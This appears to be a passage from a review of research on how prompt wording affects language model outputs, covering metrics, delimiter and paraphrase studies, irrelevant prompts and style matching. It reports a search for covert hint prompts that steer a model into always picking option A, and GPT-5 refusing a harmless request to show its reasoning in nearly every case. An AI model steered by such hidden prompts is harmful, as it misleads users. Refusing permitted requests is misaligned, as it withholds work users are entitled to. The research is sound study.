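If all ten wordings lead the model to call a review positive, the sensitivity is 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.88, and an even split gives 1. The calculation doesn't require correct labels, so a company can run it on customers' questions that nobody has labeled.

Consistency compares two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that truly belong to the same class:

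$$\text{consistency}(x,x')=1-\tfrac12\sum_y \left|p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')\right|.$$

Averaging this over pairs gives the consistency for the class. If the model labels one positive review "positive" under 70% of wordings and another under 90%, the pair's consistency is 0.8. Low consistency suggests that rewording affects some members of the class much more than others. Errica and colleagues applied both measures to models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 and, Alkaeed reports, found weaknesses that accuracy alone did not reveal.

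Both measures include the noise floor, so a tester who samples one reply per wording should also calculate them for repeated runs of a single wording and compare the results. A model that is wrong every time also scores well on both measures. Sadrieh uses a related measure, the variance of one question's score across wordings, and addresses this problem by counting only questions that the model gets right under at least one wording.

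Such per-question measures matter because the best wording often differs from question to question. Imagine a test of two questions on which wording A gets only the first right and wording B only the second. Both score 50%, so the test averages show no effect of wording, although rewording changed the result on every question. Sadrieh measured this with

$$\rho = 1-\frac{\text{gap between the best and worst wording on the test average}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst wording on each question}}.$$

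In the two-question example, $\rho$ is 1. If the same wordings were best and worst on every question, $\rho$ would be 0. Across 11 test datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, $\rho$ averaged 0.54. So more than half of the per-question variation would not show up in a comparison of overall scores, and no single wording would fix it. The main exception was HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, at about 0.15, because a few of its templates did badly on nearly every question. Sadrieh used greedy decoding, which rules out sampling noise but can exaggerate small shifts.

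### From formatting tests to 132,000 rewrites

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied the separators, capitalization and spacing in prompts without changing the words. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, though that was an extreme case. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased prompts on 20 models and 39 tasks, collecting over 6.5 million model answers. Changing the paraphrase changed which models ranked highest, so a ranking based on one prompt per task could depend on how each prompt was worded.

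These early results mostly concern models that companies have since replaced, but larger models are sensitive to wording too. Cao and colleagues found that the 70B version of Llama 2 chat did better on average than the 7B version, but its scores varied slightly more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less of the prompt than Sclar and colleagues had. Tests often put a few solved examples before the real question, and the researchers varied only the character between those examples, trying 30 options that included a new line, a comma and a hash sign. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B.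 Any of the three models could rank first, depending on the character chosen. The test has thousands of questions, so these gaps are far too large to be sampling noise.

The 70B version of Llama 3.1 was about as sensitive as the 8B version. Its gap was slightly smaller on MMLU, at 16 points, but larger on a test of common sense, at 40 points compared with 29 for the 8B version. GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?".

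The GPT-4o result shows why the range should be reported with the standard deviation. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would be under 6. GPT-4o was still sensitive to the separator, but the 46-point gap mostly reflects the effect of that one character. A question mark between examples may also look like part of a question, so it isn't clearly a neutral change.

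Other rewordings have had much smaller effects. Alkaeed cites a study in which GPT-4's score on clinical questions stayed at 0.84 when the researchers introduced three character-level errors. In another, reordering the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only about 2.8%.

In the largest of the recent studies, *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for the words that make a prompt stable. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times, giving 132,000 versions with the originals. Qwen-plus answered every version, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions whose 11 answers had a higher average score also had a smaller standard deviation, and a straight line through the data accounted for 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this relationship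 a scaling law.

Much of that pattern may be arithmetic, because occasional failures lower the average and widen the spread at the same time, whatever caused them. If all 11 answers score 90, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is zero. If one of them drops to 20, the average falls to about 84 and the standard deviation rises to about 20. With two such failures, the figures are about 77 and 27.

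The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the spread comes from wording. The study collected only one answer per version, so it has no measure of how much scores vary when the wording stays the same. The judge's instructions required it to use the whole scale and to give different scores even to subtly different answers, which would spread out the scores of 11 nearly identical replies. The rewrites also didn't all keep the meaning. Some added paragraphs of irrelevant history or fiction, and others deliberately made the request vaguer with phrases like "if applicable".

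Xie and colleagues then found that technical terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast", were unusually common in instructions with high scores and low spread. This fits the idea that a stable prompt leaves the model fewer choices, though it could also mean that some kinds of task are easier to answer consistently than others.

### Unstable models or unclear prompts?

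Pecher and colleagues argue that unclear prompts cause much of the sensitivity that earlier studies blamed on models. Many of those studies used prompts in the style of the original GPT-3 paper, which give the text and a cue for the answer but don't say what the task is or which answers are allowed. A model that gets only a film review and the word "Sentiment:" has to guess what should follow, and different wordings may lead it to different guesses.

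The researchers compared ten bare prompts with ten that stated the task and listed the possible labels. They tested the base and chat versions of three Llama models on three datasets, using greedy decoding to remove sampling noise. The table gives some of their results, measured by comparing the probabilities of the labels. SST2 is the film-review task.

| Model and test | Bare prompts: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Full instructions: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
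|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base, SST2 | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, MMLU | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat, MMLU | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B base, SST2 | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |

On MMLU, full instructions removed nearly all the spread. With bare prompts, the chat version did better than the base version but was even more sensitive to wording, so post-training alone had not solved the problem. In the last row, full instructions lowered the average and more than doubled the spread. The base models also tended to do worse with full instructions on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic.

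Bare prompts seem to cause problems because they make the labels very unlikely continuations. After a bare prompt, the labels often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, because the model gave most of the probability to other text. When two labels are both this unlikely, a trivial change to the prompt can reverse which one ranks higher. In Llama 3.1 8B base, the average probability of the label "world" on AG News was 0.00005 after bare prompts and 0.11 after full instructions. Prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities also tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 and 0.34 for Llama 2.

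Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct label from the network's activations at each layer. In the Llama 3 models, the probes did well in the middle layers with either kind of prompt, then got worse in the later layers. The researchers conclude that the models could do the task internally but failed to turn the result into an answer. That goes a little too far, because a probe learns from labelled examples and can therefore find information in the activations that the network would never have used.

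The delimiter study partly supports their argument. When Su and colleagues added a line saying which character separated the examples, Qwen2.5 7B's average score on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on the common-sense test rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. Some of the original errors must have come from uncertainty about where one example ended and the next began. But the gains on ARC-Challenge, a science test, were only 1.5 to 5 points.

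Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that recent studies with well-specified prompts still find large effects, though often from bigger changes in wording. Qwen3-8B's answer to the gas-station question also changed with the phrasing, and that question is hard to call underspecified, since a person can see without further instructions that the car has to make the trip.

Underspecification probably explains much of the sensitivity to wording in tests with bare prompts, but less of it in ordinary use, where people usually say what they want. A tester can check whether it is the cause by adding the missing information and repeating the test. If the spread shrinks sharply, the model was probably guessing what the user meant. If it doesn't, another explanation is more likely, such as a failure to process the input or a change in the kind of text the prompt resembles.

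### Why similar prompts can end up far apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain why a network treats two prompts with the same meaning differently. At each layer, the network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Let $\mathbf h_0$ and $\mathbf h_1$ be the hidden states that two paraphrases produce at the same layer, and let $\Delta\mathbf h=\mathbf h_1-\mathbf h_0$. The remaining layers turn a hidden state into a probability $\pi(y\mid\mathbf h)$ for the correct next token $y$. The quantity to explain is the change in its logarithm:

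$$\Delta\log\pi = \log\pi(y\mid\mathbf h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid\mathbf h_0).$$

If the hidden states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates this change by treating the function as a straight slope near $\mathbf h_0$:

$$\Delta\log\pi \approx \nabla_{\mathbf h}\log\pi(y\mid\mathbf h_0)^{\top}\,\Delta\mathbf h .$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf h}\log\pi$ describes how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the product of two lists of numbers, multiplied entry by entry and added up, can't exceed the product of their lengths. Within the approximation, this gives an upper limit:

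$$|\Delta\log\pi| \le \|\nabla_{\mathbf h}\log\pi(y\mid\mathbf h_0)\|\cdot\|\Delta\mathbf h\| .$$

Suppose the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 10 apart. The log probability can then change by at most 0.5, so rewording can multiply or divide the probability by at most about 1.6. If the hidden states are 70 apart, the log probability can change by at most 3.5, and the probability by a factor of at most about 33.

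Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 small models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for each question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. They also trained an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers, but the language models did not do this with prompts of the same meaning.

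Typos moved the hidden state further than stray spaces or punctuation, and both moved it further than paraphrases did. This may be because a typo breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens. Reordering the words of a template had a bigger effect than replacing one with a synonym. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

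A high limit allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. The actual change also depends on the angle between the gradient and $\Delta\mathbf h$. If they are at right angles, the first-order change is zero however far apart the hidden states are. A model could therefore have very different hidden states for two phrasings, perhaps to encode which was formal and which was casual, and still give the same answer to both. The straight-line approximation also gets less reliable as the distance grows, and the theory uses large distances to explain sensitivity. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

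They also forced the two hidden states to be identical at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced the measured sensitivity. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through those hidden states. But making the states identical would almost certainly make the later output more alike, so the experiment doesn't explain why they separated in the first place.

They also found that, in most of the models, the choice of template explained more of the variation in the score of the next token than the choice of question did. This variation doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, because a template can raise or lower the scores of all the answer options together.

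### What reduces the effect

Writing fuller instructions is the easiest way to reduce sensitivity to wording, and it often raises the average score too. Adding examples can help even more. On film reviews, adding two examples per label to otherwise bare prompts raised the average score of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut the standard deviation across wordings from 4.0 to 0.4 points. Pecher and colleagues found adding examples more reliable than calibration, which measures a model's bias towards each label on an empty input and then corrects for it.

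More detail can also have drawbacks. Xie and colleagues built a program that rewrites prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions. On coding tasks, the judge's average score rose from 77.2 to 83.2, and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. On creative writing, the standard deviation fell by more than half, but the average dropped from 78.9 to 72.6. In one example, the program adds an instruction to use QuickSort to a request for a function that sorts a list. The answers are bound to become more alike, because the new prompt fixes the choice of algorithm, which the user had left open. This helps a user who wants QuickSort, but may not help one who wanted the simplest working code.

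The main benefit of averaging scores over several wordings is a fairer measurement, since the model itself doesn't change. In the invented example, the standard deviation due to wording was 14.5 points. The average score over five randomly chosen wordings would have a standard deviation of 14.5/√5, or about 6.5 points, so a comparison of two models would depend much less on which wordings happened to be chosen.

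A product can also send several wordings of a question to the model and return the most common answer, though this requires running the model several times. This works when most wordings lead to the right answer, but it can reduce accuracy when they don't. If the five success rates in the example belonged to a question with two possible answers, a single reply to a randomly chosen wording would be right 30% of the time, while a majority vote with one reply per wording would be right only 15% of the time.

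Training for invariance aims to make the model itself less sensitive to wording. The simplest method is to train on many phrasings of each example, and Sadrieh investigated why this doesn't work better. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which is the direction and amount to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings gave opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

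Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES drops the smallest fifth of the entries in each phrasing's gradient. For each parameter, it then compares the total size of the positive and negative changes and averages only those in the direction with the larger total. If the changes from three phrasings are +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is about 1.3, while Prompt-TIES uses 2.5. A second method, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random instead.

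Sadrieh trained four models on up to 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. The two new methods nearly halved the per-question variance in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Simply mixing phrasings gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably reduce that variance. Neither did two other methods, which penalise a model when rephrasing changes its outputs or hidden states.

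Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 30%, so a spread of 14.5 points would still be about 10. The result also comes from the two smallest models, with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, because Sadrieh trained the 8-billion-parameter models with a method that adjusts far fewer parameters. Su and colleagues also trained on varied prompts, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with randomly varying separators, but found no improvement, perhaps because their training data didn't contain the kind of solved examples that the separators divide in the tests.

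## Testing whether the meaning of an instruction does the work

Comparing paraphrases varies the wording of a request while keeping its meaning fixed. To test whether the meaning matters, a tester has to change it and keep the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. Suppose the user with the long report adds "Keep the summary under 150 words", and the summaries get shorter. The model may have followed the limit, but any brisk command, or any extra sentence between the report and the reply, might also make a short reply more likely.

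### Five versions of one instruction

A tester can separate these possibilities by running the request with five different endings: the true instruction, no instruction, an irrelevant instruction, nonsense, and a reversed instruction. The irrelevant instruction is still a command but has nothing to do with response length, while the nonsense matches the true instruction only in its own length.

The table gives invented results for four imaginary models, each of which reacts to only one thing. Each figure is the percentage of 100 replies that had 150 words or fewer.

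| Ending added to the request | Reacts to meaning | Reacts to any command | Reacts to any extra text | Reacts to the topic of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: "Keep the summary under 150 words" | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Irrelevant: "Use British spelling in the summary" | 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Nonsense: "trosk blan 614 vorp sellimy dask" | 20 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Reversed: "Keep the summary over 600 words" | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

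A tester who ran only the first two versions would see a gain in every column and might conclude each time that the instruction's meaning caused it. Only the reversed instruction separates the first column from the last, where the model reacts to a mention of length but not to whether the instruction asks for longer or shorter. If all five versions gave 20%, the instruction would have had no effect, either because the model failed to process it or because a stable disposition overrode it.

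Usually, more than one of these effects contributes to the result. Suppose the first four rows came out at 80%, 20%, 45% and 30%. Of the total gain of 60 points, 10 would come from the extra text (30 − 20), 15 from the form of a command (45 − 30) and 35 from the meaning (80 − 45). With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of each difference is about 6 points, so the 10 points for extra text could be noise. The subtraction also assumes that the effects are additive, which fails when the rates are close to 0% or 100%.

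In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a control changed the conclusion. The researchers put French–English vocabulary before English test questions for a very small model trained only on French. Scores on three tests seemed to rise by 5 to 9 points, but a change of answer format had inflated this result. With the format held constant, the vocabulary raised scores by 2.33 points and unrelated filler raised them by 2.60, so the translations had contributed nothing.

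These controls matter most when many things could cause the outcome, as with accuracy or length. A placebo is hardly needed to show that a request for a sonnet caused the model to write one.

### Early results with irrelevant instructions

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021; published at a conference in 2022) reports an early version of this test. Models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Proper templates used wording such as "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence. Misleading templates contained a question about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. An irrelevant template contained a statement that boiling bonito flakes for more than a few seconds makes the stock too strong, and the null templates contained only the two sentences.

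Most of the models trained on 4 to 256 solved examples in the chosen template, while GPT-3 saw 16 examples in its prompt. Irrelevant templates worked about as well as proper ones. Null templates did far worse, so the models weren't just ignoring the added text. Results with misleading templates varied, but GPT-3 performed about the same with them as with proper ones.

The solved examples already showed the models what the task was, so the instruction could add little. Without examples, only the T0 models, which had trained on hundreds of written prompts, scored much above chance. T0++, the version with the most training data, did better on average with proper templates than with any other kind. But it scored 78% with a template that asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the question as asked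 would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

Webson and Pavlick also varied the answer words. When they swapped "yes" and "no", the median accuracy of ALBERT, their smallest model, was 22.2 points lower after 32 examples. So the meaning of some words mattered, and in these models the answer words mattered more than the question.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in a prompt's solved examples with random ones. This barely reduced accuracy on a range of tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. However, random labels are a weaker control than reversed ones, because when there are two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance.

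### What people do with the same instructions

These results suggested that models don't use instructions as people do, but that conclusion relied on an assumption about how people use them. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave similar templates to people recruited online and to four instruction-trained models. For the misleading templates, they chose sentences for which the requested task and the usual task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, had opposite answers. For example, "A female rabbit is called a buck" shares many words with a sentence saying that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female one a doe, but doesn't follow from that sentence. A participant who answered "yes" when asked about shared words had therefore done the requested task.

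People ignored irrelevant instructions and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With an irrelevant remark about Middle English between the sentences, people scored 79% and the models between 67% and 83%. When the task is easy to guess, a high score with an irrelevant instruction is therefore weak evidence that a model understands instructions poorly.

When given misleading templates, people usually did what the template asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 often did the usual task anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though not consistently. When one template asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 always judged whether the second followed from the first instead. Webson and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4's overall improvement came from its size, better training data or training on human preferences.

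### Searching for irrelevant prompts that work

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, used a program to search for irrelevant system prompts that raise test scores. Qwen3.5-27B first wrote 24 prompts in the style of personas, rituals or manuals. The researchers instructed it to avoid the subject of the test and words such as "correct" and "verify", and a filter rejected prompts that contained forbidden terms. The model under test then answered training questions with each prompt in place. In each of three rounds, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 variations on the five best prompts, for about 96 candidates in all. The researchers chose the best candidate using separate validation questions and measured its accuracy on test questions that the search had not used.

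They did this for four models on seven tests covering mathematics, medicine, science, murder mysteries and general knowledge. They compared the winners with seven stock prompts, including one for step-by-step reasoning, and with PromptWizard, a program that tunes a prompt to a particular test. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests.

| Model | Best stock prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts |
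|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The irrelevant prompts beat the best stock prompt by 8 and 13 points in the two larger models, but not in the two smaller ones. Some of these gains are too large to be due to chance. On GSM8K, a set of over a thousand school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored 92.0% with its irrelevant prompts and 83.1% with the best alternative. The murder-mystery scores are much less reliable. They differ by multiples of 2 points, which implies a test of about 50 questions and a standard error of around 7 points.

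Testing on new questions guards against a prompt that scored highest in the search by luck. But the study reports no accuracy for an empty system prompt or for irrelevant prompts that the search didn't select. If most of the 96 candidates would have done nearly as well as the selected prompt, the cause must be something they have in common.

Many of the published prompts call for a brief answer without commentary, and all the prompts meant to raise accuracy end with a line for the final answer. These features may have helped because the researchers limited every reply to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. A stock prompt that calls for long reasoning could use up the limit before the model reached its answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 47% on GSM8K with a prompt that calls for similar problems first, while the 0.8-billion-parameter version scored 54% with the step-by-step prompt. A model over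 30 times as large should not do worse on school mathematics, so the limit probably cut off many of the larger model's replies.

Many of the prompts also have some relevance to the task. One describes four figures marked A to D, three of which cast broken shadows, and asks for the letter of the one with a solid shadow. This resembles a multiple-choice question with one right answer. The researchers also searched for a single prompt to use on all seven tests. The one they found for Qwen3.5-27B is an instruction to remove everything except the answer, and it averaged 73.3%, the same as the seven specialised prompts.

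Batorski and colleagues argue that the prompts are irrelevant to the tasks. They compared embeddings and found that the prompts were about as dissimilar to the task descriptions as random text was. However, the search had removed each subject's vocabulary, and comparing a prompt with a description of the subject could easily miss a metaphor for choosing one option.

A few prompts seem unrelated to their test. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 46% with its irrelevant prompts, one of which told it to act as a scribe copying a forbidden text by candlelight. It scored 34% with the best stock prompt. Judging by the scores, the test used about 100 questions, so the standard error of the 12-point difference is around 7 points.

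The researchers also searched for prompts that would make a model misbehave in a chosen way. To make a model always choose option A, they asked Qwen3.5-27B to write prompts that hinted at the first option without naming it. One of these prompts described a cold cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. With such prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 92.2% when told outright to pick the first answer. This suggests that the model responded to the meaning of the hint. Hints did much worse when the goal was hard to suggest indirectly. The same model answered mathematics problems with a prime number 65.7% of the time when told to, but only 15.4% of the time when given hints.

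### Gibberish that still contains instructions

The study's gibberish prompts come closer to a nonsense control. The instructions for writing them required 65% to 90% of the tokens to be meaningless, with strings such as "b9#yk-w3". But the prompts had to keep enough English to tell the model to answer directly, give only a letter and use the required last line. The instructions warned against pure gibberish on the grounds that the model would fail the task. One published example includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "One char" among the symbols.

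On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish prompts and 54.4% with readable but irrelevant ones. For each of the other three models, the two scores were also within about 3 points of each other. The stories in the readable prompts therefore probably added little to accuracy beyond the short commands that both kinds of prompt contained. However, the stories strongly affected how often Qwen3.5-27B chose option A, which fell from 99.7% to 56.7% with gibberish.

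A better control would remove the story and the gibberish and leave only the English commands. If "Answer briefly and end with 'Final answer:'" did as well as the winning prompts, the commands would be enough to explain those prompts' success. The results already suggest that these commands affect the model. Prompts that the search chose for OLMo on medical questions, which ask for an option letter, scored only 14% on GSM8K, where the answer is a number.

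### When a nonsense word has a meaning for the model

A nonsense control is valid only if the nonsense means nothing to the model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, showed that a new word can have a definite effect on a model without having any meaning for people. They added one token at a time to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They then paired requests containing the token, such as "Give me a … answer", with replies of a chosen kind, such as single sentences or flattery. Training on these pairs changed only the new token's embedding.

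They measured the effect as the share of the distance between the model's normal behaviour and the training replies that the new word covered:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score with the word}-\text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training replies}-\text{normal score}}.$$

Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, while the training replies for the word meaning single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. On 100 new questions, using that word closed 98% of the gap between these lengths, giving answers of about two sentences. Seven such words closed 92% of the gap on average, and the weakest, for long answers, closed 36%.

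The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. It described the word for wrong answers as producing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the training had included no descriptions. To check these descriptions, the researchers replaced the new word in the request with its description and measured the effect again. Descriptions that a larger model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions closed 83% of the gap on average. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information, but not necessarily that Gemma can report on itself. The questions included the new word, so Gemma's answers were partly examples of the behaviour, and the larger model may have based its descriptions on those examples.

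Single-word synonyms did less well. Gemma's first suggestion closed 25% of the gap on average, and many suggestions seem to come from the word's initial embedding, before training. For example, the word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. But asking for an "identical" answer still closed 57% of the gap towards short replies. An earlier experiment had produced the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

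A person might guess that "a lack answer" should be short but would be unlikely to guess the same of "an identical answer", so a tester should use several nonsense strings and irrelevant sentences. If one of them has a large effect and the others have none, it probably means something to the model. Among the synonyms for the single-sentence word, "statement" closed 86% of the gap and "record" closed none, so the effect didn't come from just adding a request.

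### Clear instructions that models don't follow

Current models can understand an instruction and still not do what it asks. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 340 requests, each with and without an added instruction. All six models then classified the replies without being told who had written them, and each reply received the most common label among the five models that had not written it. On the 20 requests where the added instruction asked for a particular style, every model fully adopted the style at least 18 times with the instruction and at most five times without it.

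Another 20 problems came with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor had reached a wrong answer. Every model answered at least 19 of the 20 correctly, and none switched to the hinted answer. The replies mentioned the hint in 15 to 20 cases, so the models had processed and rejected it. Twenty problems are too few to rule out occasional failures, since a model that followed such hints 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of following none of the 20.

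Compliance fell sharply when the requested style was unkind or wrong for the situation. In one of the 100 items of this type, the user wants to comfort a friend whose father has just died, and the added instruction is to be excessively cheerful and playful. The table shows the number of replies of each kind.

| Model | Complied fully | Complied in part | Complied but disowned the result | Declined and offered an alternative | Refused outright |
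|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 0 | 11 | 23 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46 | 1 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 1 | 17 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26 | 0 | 13 | 61 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 91 | 0 |

Partial compliance was rare, and none of the replies simply ignored the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 asked for clarification or went off task in 60 replies without the instruction and in none with it. The instruction rarely produced the requested tone, but it changed the model's behaviour a great deal, which would not have shown up in a count of compliance alone.

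Other instructions worked better. When users asked for purely practical advice with no discussion of ethics, the share of replies that left ethics out entirely rose from 6% to 65% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 4% to 96% for Qwen3.7-Max. Claude gave the advice but objected to the instruction in 17 cases, and GPT-5 rejected the instruction and withheld the advice in 16. The judges agreed well on whether a model had resisted, but much less on how completely a compliant reply left ethics out. The judges also saw a note on what each item was meant to test. In a check on a sample of these replies and others, removing the note reduced agreement with the original labels from 96.3% to 86.6%.

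The most consistent failure was GPT-5's response to a harmless request to walk through its reasoning before answering. It declined to share the reasoning in 99 of 100 cases but still answered the question. The other five models never did this. GPT-5 usually mentioned the request when declining it, so it was much more likely following a trained rule than failing to read the prompt. Each item had only one version of the added instruction, so the study can't show whether GPT-5 would have explained more if users had asked for the main reasons behind its advice.

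## Measuring how far a model copies the user's style and tone

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's sentence length, vocabulary and level of formality, which linguists call linguistic convergence. Chat models show something like it. For example, a user who writes in hurried fragments may get a shorter, more casual reply without asking for one. One explanation is that the model may simply continue text in the same style. A rival explanation is that it may infer from a terse message that the user wants a terse reply.

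### When a match isn't copying

A reply can resemble a message without copying it. Two people discussing a broken boiler will both say "boiler" and "pressure", however differently they talk. Length can also match by accident. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured it with a formula from earlier research on human conversation. If the message has $a$ words and the reply has $b$, then

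$$\text{match} = 1-\frac{|a-b|}{a+b}.$$

For a 12-word message, a 15-word reply scores 1 − 3/27, or 0.89, and a 60-word reply scores 1 − 48/72, or 0.33.

A model can score well on this measure without adapting to the user. For example, if it always writes 12 words and the user's messages have 6, 12 and 24, its scores are 0.67, 1 and 0.67, which average 0.78. A tester can check whether the replies depend on the messages by pairing each reply with a message from a different conversation and recalculating the average. The 12-word model would still score 0.78. A model that copied the length of each message exactly would fall from 1 to 0.58 if each reply were paired with the next message, and the last reply with the first message.

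### Putting a model into a human conversation

Blevins and colleagues dealt with the problem of shared topics by giving a model one speaker's part in an existing dialogue. The model saw at least five turns, then replaced that speaker's next turn and later ones with its own. In one dialogue, hotel guests order breakfast and the other speaker asks when to bring it. The original answer begins "About seven thirty", while a small Llama model wrote "At 7:30 AM."

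The researchers compared each of the model's lines with two controls. The first was the original human line at the same point in the conversation, which shows how closely a person matched the other speaker. The second was a line from a random conversation in the same collection, which shows how much matching happens by chance.

The researchers used three collections: everyday dialogues by learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. The 16 models were the base and chat versions of four Gemma 3 and four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Besides length, the researchers measured how many of the reply's words were new, how often the reply repeated proper nouns, and how closely its use of function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, matched the message's. The table gives the share of the 48 combinations of model and collection in which the model matched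 the message significantly more closely than each control.

| Measure | Closer than a random line | Closer than the human's line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 62.5% |
| Vocabulary | 85% | 79.2% |
| Proper nouns | 100% | 35.4% |
| Function words | 38% to 88%, depending on the type of word | 10% to 56%, depending on the type of word |

The vocabulary result is the most convincing of the comparisons with humans, and it is reproducible from the published scores. Base models reused more of the other speaker's words than the humans did in all 24 cases, while chat models did so in 14 of 24.

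The length result is much less reliable. The published tables give the same 16 length scores, to five decimal places, for the film scripts and the radio interviews, which is almost certainly a copying error. In the everyday dialogues, which have different scores from those two sets, only four of the 16 models matched length more closely than the humans did.

Blevins and colleagues also cut off every reply at 40 tokens, or about 30 words. If a radio interviewer asks a 30-word question, a guest's 90-word answer scores 0.5, and a model's reply cut off at 30 words scores 1. The model would then seem to have copied the length of the question, when it had only reached the limit.

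Some of the matching on function words is similarly trivial, because two lines count as matching when neither contains a quantifier, such as "some" or "many". After "I will take ten", the human florist asked about adding "some baby's breath", while the largest base Llama model asked "Do you want them delivered?" The model's reply scores better because it contains no quantifier. In general, the model used fewer quantifiers than the humans did, whether or not the previous line contained one.

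### What prediction explains and what training changes

Base models generally copied the length, vocabulary and function words of the user's messages more than chat models did, which suggests that copying doesn't come only from training a model to please people. Blevins and colleagues suggest that pre-training is the cause, since many documents have a single author and a model has to keep the style consistent to predict them well.

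They also found that people's lines resembled their own earlier lines more than the other speaker's, and that on most measures the models' lines did too. Like a good predictor of the dialogue, the models kept up the style of the speaker they had replaced and didn't simply echo the last message.

Post-training seems to add habits that compete with copying the user's style. The largest chat version of Gemma often used conjunctions where the human had used none, as in "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" Its length score in the everyday dialogues was 0.61, below the 0.66 for random lines. A strong style of its own like this would look like a stable disposition in a test of how wording affects responses.

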